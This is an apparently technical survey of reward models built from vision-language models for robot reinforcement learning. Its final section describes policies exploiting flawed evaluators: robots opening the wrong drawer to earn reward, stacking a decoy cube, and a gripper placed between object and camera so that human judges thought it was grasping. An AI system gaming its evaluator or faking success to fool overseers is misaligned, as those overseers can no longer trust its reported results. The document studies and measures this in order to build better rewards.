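In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a VLM to predict a reward from videos of complete simulated attempts. One predicted success or failure, one a progress value between 0 and 1, and one a progress grade from 1 to 5. Policies trained on either progress reward did nearly as well as policies trained on the simulator's true success signal, while policies trained on the VLM's success-or-failure predictions did clearly worse.

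The simulator's signal was also a yes or no, so a binary reward can work when it is accurate. Errors probably explain the difference, because a wrong yes gives a failure the full reward, while a wrong grade may be off by only one level.

### Estimating progress

A progress model estimates what share of the task the robot has completed, so it can reward partial success. If we show a VLM the frames of a video in order and ask for the percentage completed at each one, it can answer 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100% from the order alone, because most videos of people or robots doing a task end with the task done.

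*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*, a 2024 paper by Ma, Hejna and colleagues, shuffles a video's frames before a VLM scores the task progress in each one. Suppose a robot pulls a drawer halfway open and the drawer slides shut again. If the frames were in order, the VLM could give steadily rising scores just because that is the usual pattern. When they are shuffled, it has to rely on how far open the drawer is in each frame, so the first and last frames should get similar scores. A program can then put the scores back in the original order.

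A common test of progress models checks whether later frames of successful demonstrations get higher scores. Liang and colleagues point out that any score that rises with time will pass. Giving a model unshuffled frames has the same weakness.

*Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) groups the shuffling method with CLIP rewards because neither requires further training. The same group includes TOPReward, which asks a VLM whether the task is complete and uses the probability of the answer "true" as the reward. These scores need no robot data, but they often need rescaling or a threshold before they are useful as rewards.

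Current systems more often train the VLM on robot videos labelled with progress. The simplest label is elapsed time, so a frame 30% of the way through a successful demonstration gets 0.3. This takes no human effort, but the label keeps rising when the robot pauses, and successful demonstrations rarely show a robot undoing its work.

ReWiND, from 2025, adds examples of lost progress by playing parts of successful demonstrations backwards. It also gives the network a position marker only for the first frame, so the network can't infer progress from frame numbers. Lee and colleagues object that rewinding ignores what the demonstration contains. Reversing a video of a robot closing a drawer gives a plausible video of a robot opening one, but reversing a video of pouring shows water rising out of a cup. Zhang and colleagues warn that a policy might exploit artefacts in physically implausible examples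 like this.

Elapsed time is an especially poor label for progress on long tasks. If a robot spends four minutes searching for a cup and one minute washing it, time-based labels mark the task as 80% complete before the robot has washed anything. *Grana* (2026) instead estimates progress on the current subtask and adds credit for the subtasks already finished.

### RoboReward

RoboReward, the system built by Lee and colleagues, gives each finished attempt a grade from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). Its training data come from two collections of real-robot videos:

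- Open X-Embodiment has about a million demonstrations on 22 types of robot. The researchers took up to 1,200 from each dataset in the collection and gave them all a 5, because demonstrations succeed.
- RoboArena contains tests of robot policies, including natural failures. People had scored each attempt from 0 to 100, and the researchers converted these scores to the five grades.

Open X-Embodiment has hardly any failures, so the researchers made some from its successes. Sometimes they kept the video and changed the instruction, so a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to "clean the pot on the stove". They also kept the instruction and cut the video short. GPT-5 mini described each video and planned the new instructions, a smaller language model wrote them, and GPT-5 mini rejected examples whose grade didn't fit. This process is too slow to run during reinforcement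 learning, so the researchers used its output to train smaller models that give a grade in one step.

The training set had 45,072 examples. Lee and colleagues used it to train two versions of Qwen3-VL, an open VLM from Alibaba, with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters. They then compared 22 models on 2,831 examples that a person had checked, with task descriptions that did not occur in training. The error is the average distance from the correct grade:

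| Model | Rank | Error, all data | Error, RoboArena only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 1 | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 4 | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 5 | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before this training | 7 | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 11 | 0.906 | 1.002 |

The first-place result is impressive for an 8-billion-parameter model, but the overall ranking may overstate the quality of GPT-5 mini and both RoboReward models. GPT-5 mini helped create and filter the failures, and the people checking the test examples could read its reasoning. On RoboArena, where the grades come from human scores, GPT-5 mini drops to fifth place.

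The RoboReward models have a similar advantage, because the failures in most of the test data come from the same process as those in their training data. When the researchers trained the 4B model without the artificial failures, its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on RoboArena barely changed, from 0.806 to 0.797. The experiment shows that training on artificial failures helps a model recognise other artificial failures, but not that it helps with natural ones.

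Accuracy also varied widely between datasets. RoboReward 8B had an error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place tasks and 1.39 on a set in which two arms handle a towel.

The researchers then used the grades to train a real robot arm. It started from a policy trained on demonstrations and practised each of two new tasks for 6,000 steps, with one reward at the end of each attempt. These are the success rates over 20 trials:

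| Source of the reward | Put a toy monkey on a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |

RoboReward beat Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics, by a wide margin on both tasks. The person's rewards did better still, though by only two trials out of 20 on the drawer task. Google has since released Gemini Robotics ER 2, which these results don't cover.

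Some of the Gemini model's errors were basic. It gave a 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed and a 2 to one that opened it. When the researchers prompted it to describe the first video, its description included the gripper closing around the handle and pulling. It had identified the objects correctly but described what usually happens instead of what the video showed.

### Large Reward Models

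RoboReward grades an attempt only at the end. Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reward Models*, wanted a reward during the attempt. They trained three separate models from Qwen3-VL 8B:

- The progress model gives the current frame a score from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1.
- The completion model answers whether the task is done, as 1 or 0.
- The contrastive model compares the current frame with an earlier one and returns +1 if the current frame is closer to the goal and −1 if it is further away.

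The training videos came from 24 sources, including real robots, simulations and people handling objects. The labels were based on the timing of 11 evenly spaced frames in each video.

The progress model predicted these labels poorly. Its average error was 0.302, compared with 0.378 for Qwen3-VL before training. Always answering 0.5 would have given an average error of about 0.27, if the test frames were spread as evenly as the training frames. Still, on the starting policy's attempts in simulation, the model's scores separated better states from worse ones fairly well, as judged by the simulator's own signals (an AUC of 0.87, where 0.5 is chance).

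For the main test, the researchers took a robot policy already trained on demonstrations and trained it further with PPO on simulated ManiSkill3 tasks:

| Reward | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 55.6% |
| Simulator's own reward | 60.7% |
| Progress model | 58.9% |
| Completion model | 57.0% |
| Contrastive model | 56.6% |
| Sum of all three | 55.3% |
| Qwen3-VL before training, progress | 54.4% |
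| Qwen3-VL before training, completion | 57.6% |
| Robometer 4B | 57.4% |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4% |
| TOPReward | 51.1% |

The differences are small. The progress model gained 3.3 points, which equals the standard deviation across repeated tests of the starting policy alone. Wu and colleagues trained only one policy per reward, so the table doesn't show how much the results would vary between training runs. Even the simulator's own reward added only five points, which left little room for any method to stand out.

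RoboReward's score is lower than the starting policy's, despite its good results on the real arm. This is probably because Wu and colleagues queried it every ten steps, although it was trained to grade finished attempts. Liang and colleagues similarly found that RoboReward filtered completed attempts well but was the worst in their tests at detecting lost progress.

On real robots, Wu and colleagues used the progress scores to choose training data instead. They recorded 60 attempts per task and scored a few frames from each. They then duplicated the best attempts, cut promising ones off shortly after their highest score and discarded the rest. The policy learned to imitate what was left:

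| Task | Starting policy | Chosen by Qwen3-VL | Chosen by the trained progress model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into bowl | 38% | 45% | 57% |
| Can onto cube | 43% | 32% | 55% |
| Open drawer | 47% | 18% | 62% |
| Tissue out of box | 8% | 95% | 88% |

These gains are much larger than the ones in simulation, and each figure comes from 60 trials. The trained model helped on all four tasks, while untrained Qwen3-VL made the policy worse on two of them. The experiment didn't include a comparison with attempts selected by a person, so it's unclear how much better the selection could have been.

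### Progress and elapsed time

Newer, larger tests suggest that progress models still rely too much on time. Liang and colleagues tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots. The best models' final scores were good enough for choosing between attempts or filtering data. But scores during an attempt tracked how much of the attempt had elapsed more closely than they tracked the state of the task.

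In *RoboValue*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with 35 tasks for two-armed robots. Their test videos include robots that make a mistake and then carry on, try to correct it and fail, or correct it successfully. Models that scored well on ordinary forward progress could still respond poorly when the robot undid its work, and they had trouble recognising a successful correction. In some examples, the score rose while the video played backwards, or it recovered after a failed correction.

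Some errors come from missing information. If a robot has to put three identical cups in a sink, picking up the second looks much like picking up the first, so one frame doesn't show how much of the task is done. In *ProgressCompass* (2026), progress models had large errors on such cases even when they received the whole history of the attempt. Each model's error fell by 77% to 82% once it received the relevant context, so the models can use the right information but mainly have trouble picking it out of a long video. The paper's method uses general-purpose VLMs to find this context, and it more than halved the error of the progress model it was added to.

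### Delay and cost

Unlike reward code, a large VLM takes noticeable time to run. Wu and colleagues measured about 0.36 seconds per query for the progress model and 0.34 seconds for the completion model on one high-end graphics processor. The contrastive model took about seven seconds because it writes a short explanation before it answers.

These delays add up during training. The simulated runs lasted about 768,000 steps. Wu and colleagues queried the model once every ten steps, about 77,000 times, and repeated its last reward in between. Running these queries one at a time on one graphics processor would take nearly eight hours with the progress model and more than six days with the contrastive model. Querying the progress model at every step would take over three days.

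Fewer queries save time, but the reward may then be based on a situation that has already changed. When the interval between queries rose from 10 steps to 16, the success rate fell from 56.6% to 52.6% with the contrastive model, but only by about two points with the progress model. Querying every five steps instead of ten did not consistently help, perhaps because consecutive frames were nearly identical.

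RoboReward avoids most of this computation because it needs only one query per attempt. With attempts of up to 70 steps, 6,000 steps of practice could require as few as 86 queries, but the policy gets feedback much less often. CLIP needs less computation per image than a VLM that writes text, and it processes the goal sentence only once. Zhang and colleagues suggest using a small model to score most steps and a large one only at important or uncertain moments.

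### What the camera shows

A reward from images also depends on how the scene looks and where the camera is placed. When Rocamonde and colleagues trained the humanoid to kneel in the standard simulator, which has abstract colours and a camera that follows the robot, the success rate was 36%. More realistic colours raised it to 91%, and a fixed camera angled slightly downwards raised it to 100%. Realistic colours probably help because CLIP learned mostly from photographs and other pictures on the internet. The camera mattered less for kneeling, but the researchers say the original view would have made some other poses impossible to judge.

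A robot arm's gripper often hides the object at the moment that decides success. When Wu and colleagues scored real attempts, they therefore averaged the three highest progress scores from each video instead of using the last frame, in which the arm might block the view. But an attempt that briefly reaches the goal and then knocks the object over can still get a high score this way.

A single camera also makes depth hard to judge. In one of the attempts that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 graded as a complete success, the gripper was still holding the toy monkey above the towel. From above, a toy held over the towel can look much like one lying on it. A second camera at table height would show the gap.

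More cameras help only if the model can use them, and a reward model's output should ideally indicate when the outcome is unclear. Liang and colleagues tested this by giving 27 models the same attempt with and without the camera view that showed the outcome. None of the models' outputs indicated that this view was missing.

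## Comparisons between images against absolute scores

A VLM that gives unreliable scores may still be able to tell which of two images is closer to the goal. Suppose one image shows a drawer 40% open and another shows it 60% open. If the VLM scores them in separate queries, it has no fixed scale, so it might give the first image 0.5 and the second 0.4. If both images are in the same query, it only has to see which drawer is open further.

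### RL-VLM-F

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *RL-VLM-F*, built a training method on this idea. For a new task, a person supplies only a sentence describing the goal. The method works as follows:

1. The policy acts in the environment, and a program stores an image of each step.
2. At regular intervals, the program draws random pairs of stored images. For opening a drawer, it draws 40 pairs every 4,000 steps.
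3. The VLM describes both images and any difference between them with respect to the goal. A second query repeats this answer and asks for a label: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is, and −1 if there is no clear difference.
4. The program discards the pairs labelled −1.
5. A small neural network, the reward model, trains on the remaining preferences. It takes one image and outputs a reward.
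6. The program recalculates the reward of every stored step, so that old experience doesn't keep outdated rewards.
7. The policy continues training on the new rewards, and the loop returns to step 1.

Asking for the label in a single query, without the separate description, lowered success on three of four tasks.

### From preferences to rewards

Step 5 uses the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward model gives images $a$ and $b$ the rewards $r(a)$ and $r(b)$, the predicted probability that the VLM prefers $a$ is

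$$P(a \succ b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,r(b) - r(a)}}$$

This is the Elo formula that REvolve applied to human choices, on a different scale. Training adjusts the network to minimise

$$L = -\sum \log P(\text{preferred} \succ \text{other})$$

over all labelled pairs. A pair with equal rewards adds 0.69 to the loss, and its contribution shrinks towards zero as the preferred image's reward pulls ahead.

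Suppose the VLM prefers $a$ in 90% of comparisons like this one. The best-fitting difference in reward is $\ln(0.9/0.1)$, or about 2.2. Now flip 20% of the labels at random. The share that favours $a$ falls to $0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2 = 74\%$, and the difference falls to $\ln(0.74/0.26)$, or about 1.05. The same calculation for other preferences gives:

| Preference for $a$ | Reward difference | Difference after flipping 20% of labels |
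|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.05 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 1.35 |

Random errors keep the images in the right order but shrink the differences between their learned rewards, especially the large ones. Systematic errors are worse, because if the VLM usually picks the wrong image, the difference changes sign and more labels only reinforce the wrong order.

If the VLM always prefers $a$, the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. RL-VLM-F stops rewards from growing without limit by keeping the network's output between −1 and 1. The largest possible difference is then 2, which corresponds to a preference of 88%, so its reward model can't quite represent the 90% in the example.

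### Results against scores and CLIP

In 2024, Wang and colleagues tested RL-VLM-F on seven simulated tasks. In one baseline, the VLM scored single images from 0 to 1, with the same number of queries and the same network design. RL-VLM-F did better than this baseline on every task. On the drawer task, the reward model trained on these scores gave a reward of zero throughout an expert's successful attempt, probably because the VLM had scored most of the training images as 0.

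Agents trained on rewards from CLIP or a similar model, BLIP-2, solved only the easiest task, balancing a pole on a cart. RL-VLM-F also matched or beat training on preferences computed from the benchmark's own reward on six of the seven tasks. The exception was folding a cloth, for which the researchers could obtain only 500 comparisons.

In three of the tasks, the researchers made the images easier for the VLM to interpret by rendering the robot arm invisible, so the arm couldn't hide the object. The policies received exact positions from the simulator, and only the reward model used images.

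The 2024 results are learning curves without a table of success rates. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, give figures from their own rerun, which used Gemini 2.0 Flash and left out directly prompted scores:

| Task | RL-VLM-F | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 100% | 100% |
| Straighten a rope | 100% | 100% |
| Push a ball into a goal | 100% | 100% |
| Move a glass of water | 100% | 0% |
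| Sweep a cube into a hole | 100% | 67% |
| Open a drawer | 100% | 33% |
| Minecraft: fight a spider | 53% | 59% |
| Minecraft: milk a cow | 50% | 37% |
| Minecraft: shear a sheep | 47% | 40% |
| Minecraft: hunt a cow | 29% | 2% |

CLIP did better here than in 2024, when it failed on the rope and the ball. One reason may be that the rerun reports the best saved version of each policy, which helps rewards that produce unstable training. Each figure comes from only three training runs with five test attempts each. The 67% for CLIP means two runs always succeeded and one never did. In Minecraft, the runs varied too much to show a clear winner.

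### Order bias

A VLM may favour an image because it comes first or second. Chen and colleagues gave ten models 100 pairs per task, with each of the two possible answers correct for half the pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered between 70% and 91% correctly, depending on the task. Gemma 3 12B scored exactly 50% on seven of the ten tasks. Random guessing would give exactly 50 out of 100 only about 8% of the time, so this model was probably choosing the same position almost every time.

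CLIP makes a different kind of error. On the drawer task, its similarity scores ordered only 7% of the pairs correctly, so it gave the higher score to the wrong image far more often than guessing would.

Putting the images in random order turns order bias into noise. If a VLM picks the first image 30% of the time regardless of content and otherwise answers correctly, random ordering makes 15% of its labels wrong. But if a program always put the older frame first, the same bias would systematically reward early states. Asking about each pair in both orders and keeping only consistent answers removes most of the problem but doubles the number of queries.

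Chen and colleagues do a similar check with less computation. They train a second network on the VLM's preferences to compare the current frame with one from 16 steps earlier. The reward is +1 or −1 if the network picks the same frame regardless of the order in which the two are presented, and 0 otherwise. Removing the check notably reduced performance.

### Cycles

A VLM might prefer $a$ to $b$, $b$ to $c$, and $c$ to $a$. No set of rewards fits all three preferences. If they are equally common in the data, the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest when all three rewards are equal, so the reward model learns nothing from them.

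Such cycles seem to be rare in small groups. In *TrustRoboReward*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had a VLM compare robot videos, and answers to questions about them, in groups of at most three. Fewer than 1% of the groups contained a cycle, whereas random answers without ties would produce a cycle in a quarter of groups of three. This comparison slightly favors the VLM because groups of two can't contain a cycle.

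Some tasks are cyclic. In a toy world built by Chen and colleagues, an agent has to keep moving clockwise around a ring. A reward based only on position can't keep rising all the way round, because the agent returns to where it started. Their agent failed to learn from such a reward, but it learned from the network that compares two moments.

### The number of queries

A set of $N$ images contains $N(N-1)/2$ pairs, which is 499,500 for 1,000 images. RL-VLM-F compares only a sample of these pairs, but it allows up to 20,000 comparisons for each of its robot-arm tasks, or 40,000 calls to the VLM. Once trained, the reward model scores new images without calling the VLM.

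Ranking several images at once yields more comparisons per model call than judging a single pair. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna to rank three, four or five images, and a ranking of five implies ten pairs. They trained reward models with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry by treating a ranking as repeated choices of the best remaining image. In each of three simulated tasks, at least one ranking size matched or beat the pairwise methods. But each task tested three ranking sizes, which gave three chances for such a result, so this is better evidence that rankings do no harm than that they improve the policy.

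Another way to save queries is to compare every image with a single anchor. *Listener-Rewarded Thinking in VLMs for Image Preferences* (2025) gives one image a score of 0.5 and derives every other score from a comparison with it, so $N$ images need only $N - 1$ comparisons. The scores depend heavily on which image is the anchor.

### What comparisons leave out

Adding 10 to every reward doesn't change the differences between rewards, so the Bradley-Terry loss stays the same. Preferences therefore don't determine which reward counts as zero. As with constant bonuses and penalties in reward code, this matters when the policy can end an episode early or prolong it.

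Preferences don't supply a threshold for success either. Early in training, the best image in storage may show a drawer that is barely open. That image is preferred in all its comparisons and gets the highest reward, but nothing in the data marks it as a failure. A program that has to decide when to stop needs something more, such as a separate question about whether the task is complete. It could also use an anchor image of a drawer open just far enough to count as a success, so that any image preferred to the anchor also counts.

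Two failures can also be impossible to rank. Suppose the goal is "put the cup on the shelf", and one attempt knocks the cup over while another never reaches it. The goal gives no reason to prefer either attempt, so a designer who cares about broken cups has to say so. *Enhancing Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning to Effectively Leverage Feedback from Large Vision-Language Models* (Luu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which VLMs often reported nonexistent differences between attempts of similar quality. RL-VLM-F lets the VLM answer −1 instead of choosing, but discarding the pair wastes the query. Treating it as a 50% preference would at least pull the two rewards together.

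### Ratings on a few levels

Luu and colleagues returned to absolute ratings, but had the VLM choose from a few named levels, such as "bad", "average" and "good", instead of giving a score from 0 to 1. Their method, ERL-VLM, trains a reward model so that the total reward of each attempt falls within the band for the level the VLM assigned.

The researchers compared ERL-VLM with RL-VLM-F, using the same VLM, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the same number of queries for both. ERL-VLM did best on six of seven tasks or groups of tasks, and the two methods were about equal at opening a drawer. RL-VLM-F nearly failed on a set of 20 simulated household tasks, where the budget allowed only 75 comparisons per task. The researchers argue that this happened because one comparison conveys little, whereas a rating places an attempt on the same scale as all the others.

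Two levels worked best for sweeping an object into a hole, where the object is either in or not, and three worked best for opening a drawer. Four levels did worse on both tasks, probably because the VLM applied them less consistently.

With ratings, almost every attempt early in training is "bad", so a reward model can predict "bad" for everything, much like the one that output only zeros in 2024. Luu and colleagues made sure that every training batch contained all the levels, and they replaced the usual loss with one less sensitive to wrong labels. The new loss helped most. RL-VLM-F didn't get equivalent improvements, so the experiment compares two complete methods and can't show that ratings work better than comparisons.

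### Robometer

Comparisons can also help train a general reward model that works on new tasks without further training. For *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) collected over a million videos from 21 kinds of robot, as well as some videos of people. Progress in successful demonstrations can be labeled by elapsed time, but progress in failed attempts can't, because nobody knows how far each one got. Failed attempts can still be used in comparisons, which require knowing only that the success was better.

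The system, built on Qwen3-VL 4B, has three outputs: progress at each frame, success at each frame, and a preference between two videos. The researchers made the preference labels automatically from three sources:

- a better and a worse attempt at the same instruction
- a video that matches the instruction and one of a different task
- a normal video and a version that runs partly backwards

Both videos in a pair have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a clue.

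The researchers removed parts of the training and tested the results on videos from scenes the model had not seen. Kendall's tau measures how well the final scores rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts:

| Training | Correlation of progress with time in successful videos | Kendall's tau | Gap in final score between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
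| With preferences | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| With preferences and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

The first column barely changes, so the common test of whether scores rise during a success would not have shown the improvement. The second row is the clearest evidence that comparisons help, because the third row also adds data. Data matters too. When the researchers trained Robometer on RoboReward's data, its tau was 0.55, compared with 0.50 for RoboReward 4B.

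On a real arm, training with Robometer's rewards raised success from 20% to 85% on a one-stage task, while RoboReward 4B reached 55%. On a two-stage task, Robometer reached 70% and RoboReward stayed at 20%. Each figure comes from 20 trials. Part of the gap arose because RoboReward often gave the top score for handling the wrong object, which ended the attempt early. Training on comparisons doesn't prevent this kind of error, since Luo and colleagues found that policies trained with either model's rewards learned to open the wrong drawer more often.

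### Changing only the question

*TrustRoboReward* provides the cleanest recent test of comparisons against absolute scores. GPT-5 mini graded items from 1 to 5 and also compared them in pairs. In 20% of the pairs, it chose the item it had graded lower. For GPT-5 mini and three other VLMs, the comparisons agreed better with human experts' rankings than the grades did.

The researchers use the comparisons to correct the grades, changing them as little as possible. Suppose the comparisons order four videos from worst to best, and their respective grades are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The middle two grades contradict the order, so the program replaces both with their average, 2.5, rounded up to 3. The grades no longer contradict any comparison, although two videos are now tied.

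That experiment measures label quality. A brief search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that changed only the question and then trained policies on both kinds of answer. Wu and colleagues came close with their progress and contrastive models, but the resulting policies' success rates were too similar to interpret.

Absolute scores now seem to work as well as comparisons when a model trained on graded videos judges short, finished attempts. The simulated tests by Lee and colleagues support this, and across versions of their reward model, more accurate grades went with better policies (a correlation of 0.83). Ratings are also reasonable when the outcome has two or three obvious levels and queries are scarce. The evidence still favors comparisons when an untrained VLM must judge small differences, or when the training data include ungraded failures. Robometer uses comparisons mainly for training,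 though, and gives the robot an absolute progress score as its reward.

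## How policies exploit rewards based on images

Like the Mirage reward in the maze, a visual reward can look accurate on recorded attempts and still mislead a policy trained on it. If the VLM wrongly accepts one kind of failure, training makes that failure more common, so the error rate can rise far above the one measured on the recordings even though the VLM hasn't changed. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe a general pattern in which strong optimisation pushes a policy into cases that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where its scores are least reliable.

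### Errors per frame and errors per attempt

Suppose a VLM checks all 200 frames of each attempt and wrongly reports success on 2% of the frames that show none. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in a failed attempt is

$$1 - 0.98^{200} \approx 0.98$$

So a detector that is right about 98% of unsuccessful frames also rewards 98% of failed attempts, four times each on average.

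Independent errors would still do limited damage. If every attempt has the same length, a failed one collects about four false rewards whatever the robot does, so the policy can't get more of them by changing its behaviour. They mostly add noise. (The damage is greater if the first reported success ends the attempt, because a false one then arrives after 50 frames on average.)

Real errors depend on what the picture shows. Suppose all the false successes come from one pose, in which the gripper hides the gap between a drawer and its cabinet. The pose makes up 2% of the recorded frames, so the measured error rate is the same as before. But a policy that reaches the pose in 20 frames and stays there collects 180 false rewards instead of four, and more training only makes it better at reaching the pose.

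### CRITICHACK

In October 2026, Luo and colleagues published CRITICHACK, which they built to measure what a policy learns from a visual reward. They train a robot policy on a fixed reward model, then classify the robot's behaviour from the simulator's record of joints and contacts, which the reward model never receives.

In the main task, a robot arm has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet by at least 54 mm. The upper drawer is already partly open. An attempt counts as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulls the upper drawer more than 20 mm further and doesn't complete the task. The policy is a diffusion policy, a neural network that turns random noise into short sequences of movements. It first learned from demonstrations, then practised for 5,040 attempts with PPO.

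The researchers compared Robometer and RoboReward 8B with a control reward, the simulator's own measurement of how far the middle drawer had opened. Before this training, the policy succeeded in 17.2% of 512 test attempts and opened the wrong drawer in 14.1%. The table gives the changes in percentage points:

| Reward used in training | Success | Wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 |
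| RoboReward 8B | +5.9 | +11.6 |
| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 | +1.6 |

The reward and the success rate both rose in all five training runs with Robometer. Robometer's average score rose by 0.137 in these runs but by only 0.062 in the control runs, even though the control runs produced more successes.

A test on recordings wouldn't have revealed the problem either. Robometer separated the initial policy's successes from its failures with an AUC of 0.85, but most of those failures achieved very little and were easy to recognise. When the comparison included only wrong-drawer failures, the AUC was 0.54, barely better than chance.

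### Why the wrong drawer becomes more common

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula. If training maximises a reward $r$ but penalises departures from the initial policy $\pi_0$, the best policy gives each possible attempt $\tau$ a probability of

$$\pi(\tau) \propto \pi_0(\tau)\, e^{r(\tau)/\beta}$$

where a larger $\beta$ means a stronger penalty. Here is a simplified calculation for Robometer with $\beta = 0.5$, which treats every attempt in a group as having the group's average score:

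| Outcome | Share before | Average score | $e^{r/\beta}$ | Predicted share | Measured share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17.2% | 0.64 | 3.60 | 29.7% | 27.4% |
| Wrong drawer | 14.1% | 0.61 | 3.39 | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| Other failure | 68.7% | 0.18 | 1.43 | 47.3% | 47.6% |

This $\beta$ roughly matches the size of the measured change, and a larger $\beta$ gives smaller shifts in the same direction. Opening the wrong drawer becomes more common because it scores higher than the ordinary failures it replaces, even if it scores no higher than success.

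The researchers also used the formula to make predictions before training on a second task, in which the robot had to stack a bright red cube on a block while a nearly identical decoy cube sat beside the red one. The initial policy chose a cube largely by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores when the stacked cube came from one of the two positions, whichever cube was there. Luo and colleagues predicted that training would increase decoy stacks only when the decoy was in that position. In that arrangement, decoy stacks rose from 20% to 69% of attempts. With the cubes swapped, they fell from 18% to zero. This is strong evidence for the explanation, since the reward model and the cubes were the same in both arrangements.

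Stronger optimisation can also reduce the number of successes. In a more restricted experiment, training could only select among 24 fixed noise sequences for the diffusion policy. In one run, the average Robometer score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, while successes fell from 12 to 4 out of 64 and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54.

The effect also appeared on a real arm, where the researchers ran the simulator-trained policies without further training. The initial policy opened the wrong drawer in 8.3% of 120 trials, the Robometer policies in 24.2% and the control policies in 10.0%.

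In these experiments, training amplified a mistake that the initial policy already made in about one attempt in seven. The experiments don't show how often a policy discovers an exploit it has never tried.

### Rising reward without a single success

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case in a simulated task called Assemble-Nut, where a robot arm has to pick up a nut and fit it over a peg. A VLM received the task description and judged whether the robot had succeeded. The reward rose during training, but the policy never completed the task. The VLM often classified attempts as successful when the robot had only picked up the nut.

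Their remedy, Demo2Reward, rewrites the task description before training starts:

1. A person labels the moment of success in a few demonstrations, three per task in simulation. A program cuts each demonstration into clips that all start at the beginning and end at successive frames, so most of them show an unfinished task.
2. The VLM judges the clips using the current description. A second VLM receives examples of the mistakes and proposes a new description.
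3. The program keeps the new description if it improves the share of unfinished clips correctly rejected plus 0.01 times the share of successes correctly accepted.

The researchers repeat the 100-step search ten times and keep the best description. Accepted successes have little weight, so each description's score depends almost entirely on false positives.

On a task of picking up a can and placing it elsewhere, the false-positive rate fell from 26.1% to zero, but the share of successes that the VLM recognised also fell, from 100% to 68.8%. Both rates were measured on the demonstrations used for tuning, so the error rates on new videos are probably higher.

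Policies trained with the new descriptions still performed better. Gumbsch and colleagues report success rates up to 40% higher on four tasks, including Assemble-Nut. On one of the four, the policy nearly matched the performance reached with the true reward. When a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, its success rate after about 100 attempts was 20% higher than with the original description, and similar to that from training on a hand-defined success check.

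Some of the descriptions were wrong. One called a blue stick red, apparently because the VLM perceived it as red next to the gripper. Such a description may stop working when the camera or the VLM changes. The tuning clips also come only from successful demonstrations. They can teach the VLM to reject a nut that is still in the gripper, but they contain no example of a robot opening the wrong drawer.

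### False positives against false negatives

Demo2Reward accepts more false negatives to remove false positives. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, had argued that false positives do more harm than false negatives. They trained agents in three games with rewards based on the similarity between the agent's behaviour and an instruction. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, agents received reward even for falling off cliffs. In a MiniGrid task, agents scored 12.4 and 19.4 with the two VLM rewards, 24.9 with no added reward, and 55.5 with a reward for exploring new situations.

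Huang and colleagues compared false negatives with false positives by introducing each into a perfect reward separately. For false negatives, they withheld the reward at a certain percentage of the goal locations. For false positives, they added a one-off reward of 0.1 at the same percentage of all locations on the map. The false positives did more harm, but there were also many more of them, because a map has many more ordinary locations than goals. The researchers also acknowledge that their very sparse tasks may exaggerate the harm from false positives.

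A simpler argument also supports their conclusion that false positives do more harm than false negatives. Suppose that 1% of attempts succeed early in training. If the VLM wrongly rewards 10% of failures, about ten failures are rewarded for every success, so 91% of the rewards reinforce failures. If it instead misses 10% of successes and rewards no failures, the policy loses a tenth of its rewards, but the rest are correct. Training also moves the policy towards failures that the VLM accepts and away from successes that it rejects.

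Later results mostly agree. Demo2Reward improved policies even though its VLM missed almost a third of the successes on the can task. But in one CRITICHACK variant, the robot received no reward if any drawer other than the middle one moved by more than 1 mm. This condition rejected 85 of the initial policy's 88 successes, and training reduced successes from 88 to 25 out of 512. False negatives seem tolerable only if the policy can still find enough successes that the reward accepts.

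### Where the false successes come from

The best-known case exploited the camera's viewpoint and involved human judges. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes agents trained on people's choices between pairs of short clips. According to OpenAI's post about this research, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), one robot that was supposed to grasp an object instead placed its gripper between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The robot could learn this without any concept of a camera, because people preferred the clips in which the gripper seemed to be in the right place, and training reinforced what they preferred.

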